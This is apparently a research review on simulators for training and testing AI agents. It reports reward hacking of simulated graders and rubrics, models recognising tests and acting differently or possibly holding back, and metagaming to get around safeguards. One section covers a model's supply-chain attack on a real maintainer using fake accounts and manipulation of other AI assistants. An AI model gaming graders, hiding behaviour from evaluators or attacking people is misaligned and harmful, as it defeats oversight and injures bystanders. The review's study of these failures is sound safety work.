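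Even a perfectly measured 50% would not rule out exploitation, because training can select behavior that exploits a simulator even if the policy can't predict the simulator's verdicts. The Doom policy that stopped the fireballs could only output movements, so it could not have answered a question about the simulator. A language model can answer questions, but training in SocioHack rewards it for writing plans, which doesn't ensure that it can explain why they succeed. When Liu and colleagues asked the policy model to criticize the plans that training had produced, it flagged only 37% of the loopholes as exploitative.

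High accuracy would also have been ambiguous, because a model that understood the rules could often tell which plan deserved more points without knowing anything about the simulator's errors. Unless the matching removed every difference that the rules could explain, the low accuracy is about as much evidence against a conscious understanding of the rules as it is against an understanding of the simulator.

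It also matters which version of the model took the test. Liu and colleagues call it "the policy LLM" without specifying whether it had the original or the trained weights. The original model's answers could not show the effects of training. Testing both versions would be more useful, because higher accuracy after training would show that the model had learned something about the scores.

A better probe would measure what training did to the policy's behaviour. For each plan, researchers can calculate

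$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(y) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y)$$

which is positive if training made the plan more probable. They could then test whether this number is higher for plans that the simulator overrates. Such a test requires knowing $e(y)$ for a sample of plans, but it doesn't require the policy to explain or predict anything.

The probabilities a policy assigns to answers can show when it has stopped improving, even while its training score keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes a measure that takes answers written with the scoring rubric in view and calculates the probability the policy assigns to them without the rubric. In all four main training runs, this measure correlated with the scores of a stronger panel of judges at 0.91 to 0.97. With a weak training judge, the measure peaked partway through training, while that judge's scores kept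 rising until the end or close to it.

### What matching real loopholes adds

The Historical amendments provide evidence from outside the simulator because regulators wrote them in response to weaknesses in actual institutions. A plan that worked only because of a simulator error would probably not match one, so the high precision makes it unlikely that the policy mostly produced nonsense that happened to score well.

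Matching is less informative about what training taught the policy. Best-of-N sampling, which involves no training, already had a precision of 84.34%. The original model evidently knew a lot about regulatory loopholes, perhaps because its pretraining data included text about these same cases. Training added 6.5 points to precision and 7.5 to recall. A policy could make those gains while learning to phrase its plans in ways the simulator overrates. Matching depends on the mechanism a plan describes, so a plan can describe a real loophole and still rank highly because of a simulator error.

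The Fictional environments reduce the role of memory, since the training data could not have included amendments to an interstellar alliance's charter. But the trained policy did worse there than best-of-N sampling. Training on the Historical set alone transferred to the other two sets, where its best checkpoint beat direct training by more than 15 points. That is evidence of general skill at finding loopholes, but the same Gemini model scored the plans in every set, so habits that raised its scores could also have transferred.

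Gemini also judged the matches, and it can be lenient. One plan in a privacy environment removed pre-ticked consent boxes. Gemini matched it to an amendment banning such boxes, although the plan did what the amendment required. Liu and colleagues argue that such matches don't inflate recall, because an earlier plan had usually exploited the weakness and triggered the patch. The matches could still inflate precision.

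People with legal backgrounds checked 100 pairs of plans and amendments. In an earlier version of the paper, two annotators agreed with each other on 83 pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 65 of those. In the current version, a third annotator settled disagreements, and the judge agreed with the human labels on 93 of 100 pairs. The judge disagreed with both annotators on 18 pairs in the earlier version but with the human labels on only 7 in the current one, so the labels or the pairs must have changed. Annotators rejected 12 of the judge's 36 matches in the earlier check and 3 of 50 in the current one. The 90.85% precision is therefore much better supported if the current check is the one to trust.

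Plans that matched no amendment lack this historical support. The Historical set had 29 of them, which implies about 317 distinct plans in total at the reported precision. Some may exploit real loopholes that regulators haven't yet closed. In a drug-patent environment, the policy's early discoveries matched a 2003 law and a 2013 court ruling, and later ones resembled practices that are still legal but that bills in the US Congress would restrict. Other plans may work only in the simulator. Two annotators judged whether the 29 plans were feasible and agreed on 25, but a feasible plan need not exploit anything. Liu and colleagues concluded that most were ordinary compliant behaviour that happened to earn points.

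Patching adds another ambiguity. In runs extended to 100 rounds, the policy often kept an old loophole and rewrote the plan so that it appeared to comply with the patch. The policy was exploiting the rules if the patch's wording left the loophole open, but it was exploiting Gemini if the patch forbade the plan and Gemini failed to notice.

### Scoring the same plans again

A second simulator can distinguish these possibilities if it comes from a different model family and gets the same actions, dynamics and rubric. Researchers would collect fresh plans from the policy before, during and after training, have both simulators score them, and compare the gains. The plans must be fresh because record-setting plans score high partly by luck. Each version of the policy must also write its plans under the same patches, because extra rules alone can lower scores. In four of the five extended runs,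 scores peaked early and then declined, and in the airline environment the best plan came at the start.

*LOGIGEN* includes a test of this kind with simulated customers. The researchers trained one agent with a customer model at a low temperature, which made the customer's replies predictable, and another at a higher temperature. The first agent earned more reward and learned faster. But when GPT-4.1 played the customer, the first agent's performance rose and then fell as training continued. The training reward did not show this decline. The researchers conclude that the agent had learned phrasings that drew favourable replies from one particular customer, and that varied customers reduce the problem.

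Gains can also persist when the simulator changes. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a user simulator trained on human conversations. Across eight environments, agents trained with it outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulator, under all nine user models not used in training. The advantage is therefore unlikely to come from the quirks of one model.

Agreement between simulators is weaker evidence when they make similar mistakes. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that customer-service agents succeeded with 63.6% of real people, but did better when most general-purpose language models played the customer, with success rates of up to 77.8%. A second simulator from this group would often have repeated the first one's overestimate. Similarly, in the experiments on rubric-based training, a weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often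 as a strong one, but both made nearly the same mix of errors, such as accepting an answer that met only half of a requirement.

Human experts are therefore needed as well. They would first apply SocioHack's written dynamics to each plan by hand to estimate $v(y)$. Suppose training raises the average score from 100 to 180 under the original simulator, from 100 to 130 under a second one and from 100 to 110 under the experts. Of the 80-point gain, 10 points come from the rules, 20 from errors that both simulators share, and 50 from errors specific to the simulator used in training.

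The experts would then say whether each plan would work in the real institution, which would test the simulator's dynamics. There are about 317 distinct Historical plans, so the task is manageable, but the 17 disagreements in the matching check suggest that each plan needs at least two experts. The experts should not know which version of the policy wrote a plan. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) used a blind design like this for customer-service agents, in which 36 people held 239 conversations with two agents trained on different simulators.

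In rubric-based training, replacing the weak judge with a strong one brought the training scores close to the independent panel's. But judges who compared the answers without the rubric preferred the original model to the trained one, because the rubric rewarded completeness and the trained model's answers had become less accurate and less concise. In SocioHack's terms, the judge is the simulator and the rubric is the rules, so a policy can still exploit the rules after the simulator is fixed.

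Researchers could also plant an error in the simulator. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a testbed that gives judges known biases and tracks how those biases lead to reward hacking. In SocioHack, researchers could have the simulator ignore readmissions whenever a hospital's plan mentions a follow-up call, then count how often the policy mentions one during training. If the mentions became common, they could repeat the paired-plan test on that policy. A near-chance result from a policy known to be exploiting the simulator would show that the test can't detect exploitation.

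## Whether agents act differently when the tools are real

SocioHack tested whether a simulator scored plans correctly. But even with a correct simulator, a developer can misjudge an agent that acts differently with live tools. No study has measured this difference in an agent trained on simulated safety costs, so the evidence comes from models trained in other ways.

### Unfamiliar inputs and recognised simulations

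An agent may act differently with real tools, even if it can't tell whether they are real, because it meets inputs that its simulated training never contained. Liu and colleagues found that when users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5's error rate on tool calls rose from 13.5% to 28.5%, and the error rate of Qwen3-Next-80B, an open model, rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in Chinese where the software expected English.

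It may also recognise a simulation and behave differently for that reason. Suppose an agent does harm in a share $h_1$ of the runs in which it suspects a simulation and a share $h_0$ of the others. Let $s_{\text{sim}}$ and $s_{\text{real}}$ be the shares of simulated and real runs in which it has this suspicion. If nothing else differs, the cost gap is

$$(s_{\text{sim}} - s_{\text{real}})(h_0 - h_1)$$

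For example, an agent might suspect a simulation in 90% of simulated runs and 5% of real ones. If it does harm in 2% of the runs where it suspects a simulation and 10% of the others, its harm rate is 2.8% in simulation and 9.6% in reality. The harm rate would instead be higher in simulation if suspicion made the agent bolder, as it might if the agent thinks nobody can get hurt.

The two causes are hard to separate because an odd input is also a clue that the setting is simulated. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026), language models look after the crew of a simulated habitat. Early agents noticed that crew members had placeholder names and that two readings had the same timestamp. After the researchers fixed these errors, the words "simulation", "simulator" and "simulated" appeared in only three reports from 672 runs, and the agent didn't claim to be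 in a simulation in any of the three. But some models' accompanying reasoning differed from their reports on this point, so a report that doesn't mention simulation is weak evidence that the agent believed the habitat was real.

The task itself can also reveal that it is a test, for instance if a forbidden shortcut is too conveniently placed. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) isolates the environment's contribution by having the simulator recreate ordinary, harmless sessions, so that any extra suspicion must come from the environment. The researchers also run the model inside the same software that connects it to its tools in deployment.

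### From describing a transfer to making one

A model's behaviour can change as soon as it gets tools, even simulated ones. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, with requests to transfer money. The rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around the limit.

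The models received each request under three conditions. In the first, they had no tools and could only answer in text. In the second, they had a transfer tool that recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through. In the third, the tool blocked such transfers. A Python program simulated the transfers using an invented bank ledger, so no real money moved.

Some requests added pressure by calling the transfer an internal adjustment, requiring arithmetic, claiming special authority or describing an emergency. The text columns below show how often an answer broke the rules, and the tool columns show how often a model attempted or completed a prohibited transfer.

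| Type of request | Llama, text | Llama, tools | Mistral, text | Mistral, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added pressure | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

Llama never gave advice that broke the rules, but when it had tools it attempted or made a prohibited transfer in most runs of three kinds. The abstract describes both models as perfectly compliant in text, but Mistral sometimes broke the rules there, and in emergencies it did so at the same rate with and without tools. The text-only and tool-use rates also measure different things, because a model without tools cannot attempt a transfer. The comparison would have been fairer if the text-only model had been asked to write out the tool call it would make.

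For Llama's arithmetic requests, Yu and colleagues report attempted violations in 82% of cases and completed ones in 41%. They conclude that judging by outcomes misses many attempts. However, the rates appear to be out of 100 runs, half of which used the tool that blocks prohibited transfers. If Llama attempted 41 such transfers in each half, and all of them succeeded without blocking and none with it, the totals would be 82 and 41. The gap may therefore only reflect how many runs had blocking switched on.

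One published example also casts doubt on how well the conditions were matched. Given the same request to move $2,000, the model made two transfers of $1,000 with the permissive tool but tried to send the full sum with the blocking tool. The first call should have been the same in both conditions, because Yu and colleagues used settings meant to remove randomness.

The experiment compares text with simulated tools, so it can't show how agents act when the tools are real. It still gives developers a reason to score an agent's tool calls, including blocked ones, as well as what the agent writes about them.

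### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI has compared simulated with real use on a large scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took de-identified ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next response.

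Language-model graders checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as inventing facts or misreporting what a tool returned. After the new model's release, the same graders checked real conversations with it. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series.

When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. But its forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The forecasts were too low for 12 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour and too high for seven.

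The simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better forecast.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 respond to messages from its own real conversations. Let $r_{\text{old}}$ be the simulated rate using the previous model's conversations, $r_{\text{own}}$ the simulated rate using GPT-5.4's own, and $r_{\text{real}}$ the real rate. The forecast error is then a product of two factors:

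$$\frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{old}}} = \frac{r_{\text{real}}}{r_{\text{own}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{own}}}{r_{\text{old}}}$$

The first factor comes from differences between the simulated and real environments, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same in both. The second comes from the change in conversations. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest error for any misbehaviour would have been a factor of about 2.5. Differences between the environments must therefore account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator error.

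Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software used to generate responses and the version in production, which they have since fixed. It is less likely that the model recognised the simulation. GPT-5.4 was forecast to mention being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 simulated responses, close to the real rate of 2.2. The model could have recognised the simulation without mentioning it, but the result shows that behaviour can change a great deal without a comparable rise in how often a model says it suspects a test.

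The method regenerates only one response per conversation, so it is better suited to examining an agent's next step than harm that builds up over a long run. It can also miss very rare failures.

### Four aids for simulated tools

Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because each tool's result depends on files and services outside the conversation. For this part of the study, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, the company's coding agent. A language model simulated the tools, and the researchers gave it four aids.

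The simulator could read the original session, so a repeated call received the same result as before, including any failure. Reproducing failures matters for safety because, according to Williams and colleagues, unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. The simulator also had a copy of the code from the time of the session, where it could run commands that needed no outside services. It could check a database of past tool calls to see what particular tools usually return, and it had read-only access to network services. In the PocketOS case, such access might have revealed that the backups were stored in the volume the agent was about to delete.

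To measure realism, the researchers showed another language model, based on GPT-5.4, the beginning of a session and two versions of the final turn, one real and one using simulated tools. They asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four, close to the 50% that guessing would produce.

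This shows that the aids removed the flaws that had let this discriminator identify the simulation nearly nine times out of ten. Another discriminator might still find flaws, especially since the researchers had revised the simulator's instructions over several rounds to raise its score against this one. An average near 50% could also come from simulations that are convincing for some tools and poor for others. The agent was GPT-5.4 in the real version and GPT-5.5 in the simulated one, so the discriminator was comparing more than the tool results.

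Parity also does not show that the agent itself would be fooled, because an agent can test its surroundings, while the discriminator only reads a finished record. For example, the agent could compute a checksum and compare it with the one a tool returned.

For safety training, the most serious limitation is that a simulated tool result can be plausible but wrong. Williams and colleagues compared how often GPT-5.4 misbehaved with real and simulated tools and found similar rates. This is more direct and better evidence for the simulator than its score against the discriminator.

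### How easily models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to read complete records of its own runs and classify each one as a test or real use. It classed 98.9–100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of production conversations. Most of these judgements were based on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py.

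These figures measure how well models can detect a test when asked. Models mention that they might be in a test much less often while working. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 1.2–26.8% of runs on two groups of such tests, and in 0.018% of production conversations. Replaying real conversations largely removed the difference, bringing all measures of test awareness within a factor of 2.6 of their production rates.

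OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. A discriminator based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic.

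OpenAI considers the 42.6% figure more informative about awareness because the original traffic came from a mix of models. But that mix doesn't affect the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol, which faced the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra either recognised the simulation more often than Sol or was more likely to say so. Either way, the discriminator's score poorly predicted what the agent would write in its reasoning.

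OpenAI's November 2026 system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Based on uneven scores, Mowshowitz suspects that the newer model held back on some biology tests because it sensed it was being tested. A rise in awareness alone does not show that behaviour changed.

### A real person whom the model called simulated

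In July 2026, a model with live tools made the opposite mistake. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others use). It submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer had nothing to do with the test, but Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated "personas".

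Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation with simulated tools. They inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person or that the model was on the real internet into the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks. The more they inserted, the more often Mythos 5 answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But it attacked in every run, even with all 16. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

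The model often gave poor reasons for calling the maintainer simulated. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers use such files too. Every clearly invalid reason that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this motivated reasoning because that conclusion supported continuing with the task.

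An agent's stated belief that it is in a simulation may therefore be an excuse for its action rather than the cause. This also complicates the formula for the cost gap, which assumes that suspicion changes behaviour. If the agent would have attacked anyway, removing the clues it cites will not make it safer.

The follow-up is one of the few cases in which researchers used a simulation to reproduce harmful behaviour seen with live tools. In a wider set of 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Researchers modelled the scenarios on real incidents, so these rates don't predict how often such attacks would happen in ordinary use, but they show that simulated tools can expose a danger that also exists with live ones.

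### When awareness makes an agent bolder or more careful

Järviniemi and colleagues distinguish simulation awareness from awareness of being in an alignment test, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A test may overstate the danger if the model attacks more freely because it thinks its targets are simulated, or understate it if the model holds back because it thinks researchers are checking its conduct. A model can suspect both in the same run.

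In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other six models. This awareness might explain some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks, but Mythos 5 attacked almost twice as often and rarely said that its results were fabricated.

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had already looked for this effect. GPT-6 Astra sometimes cited real flaws in the simulation to justify an attack, but it also cited flaws that did not exist. In one case, it took a 64-character code for a fake because it counted only 63 characters. In other runs, it attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real. Souly and colleagues conclude that simulation awareness may have driven some of the attacks, but they could not determine how many.

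Making the simulation more realistic did not clearly reduce attacks. In an early version, GPT-6 Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%), according to the system card. In the improved version, Souly and colleagues found that it tried to deliver malicious code in 29% of runs. The increase can't be attributed to realism, because the versions differed in other ways too and the two rates may not cover exactly the same actions. But if obvious flaws had been the main cause of the attacks, the rate should have fallen sharply.

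Models seem more likely to act carefully when they recognise an alignment test. Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less often but also recognised the test's purpose more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement would remain in real use. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a similar problem with GPT-6 Astra. The model voiced awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo therefore considered the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weak evidence.

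*SayDo* (2026) tests language models that control simulated robots. In its runs with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, 24% of those that showed evaluation awareness were unsafe, compared with 39% of the others. If awareness caused the whole difference, and a fifth of simulated runs but no real ones showed it, simulation would understate the unsafe rate by three percentage points. But the difference may arise because awareness is more common in scenarios where the hazard is easy to spot. Awareness also does not always lead to caution. In one run, a model wrote that the "correct" behaviour in a simulated test might be to refuse to pour a liquid, and then poured it.

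In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, voiced awareness did not explain why GPT-6 Astra looked safer than GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. When OpenAI excluded every task on which either model had voiced awareness, GPT-6 Astra still received 57% fewer flags. However, this check misses any awareness that a model doesn't voice, and OpenAI also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less likely than its predecessor's to reveal misbehaviour.

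To show that awareness of being tested causes a model to behave differently, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several attempts. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed reasoning about evaluation in a model's chain of thought, which changed how often the model took covert actions. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) adjusted models' awareness of tests and found effects whose size and direction varied by model. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Awareness can therefore change behaviour, but a developer can't assume that it always does, or that it always makes the model safer.

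### Recognising a simulation and learning to exploit it

A model may recognise simulations because it has read about AI tests, because it can work out from odd details that a scenario is simulated, or because training rewarded it for telling simulations apart from reality. Only the third explanation would mean that safety training had taught the agent to behave well only in simulations, and none of these studies of awareness shows that this has happened.

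The system card comes closest to tracking awareness during training. OpenAI found a slight increase in metagaming during GPT-6 Astra's training, though it varied between datasets. Metagaming is reasoning about how a model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. OpenAI says elsewhere that it is not harmful in itself, but that a model needs it to circumvent safeguards deliberately, and that it may stop appearing in the written reasoning as training continues. The increase does not show which part of the training caused it or whether the model behaved worse with live tools.

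Researchers can train a model to behave differently in tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model deliberately trained to add type hints, a kind of label in Python code, during evaluations but not in deployment. It also cites Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who found that models that learn about evaluations during training may act more safely in tests, even if they never mention being tested. Neither result shows that training on simulated safety costs produces such behaviour by accident.

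The earlier invented example shows how this could happen. The agent suspected a simulation in 90% of simulated runs, so training would mostly affect what it does when suspicious. Suppose training eliminates harm whenever the agent is suspicious and changes nothing else. The harm rate falls from 2.8% to 1.0% in simulation, but only from 9.6% to 9.5% in reality. Researchers could detect this by measuring harm during training both in simulation and with the real tools on a disposable system. If simulated harm fell much more than real harm, they could change the agent's suspicion directly, as Schoen and colleagues did, to test whether recognizing the simulation was the cause.
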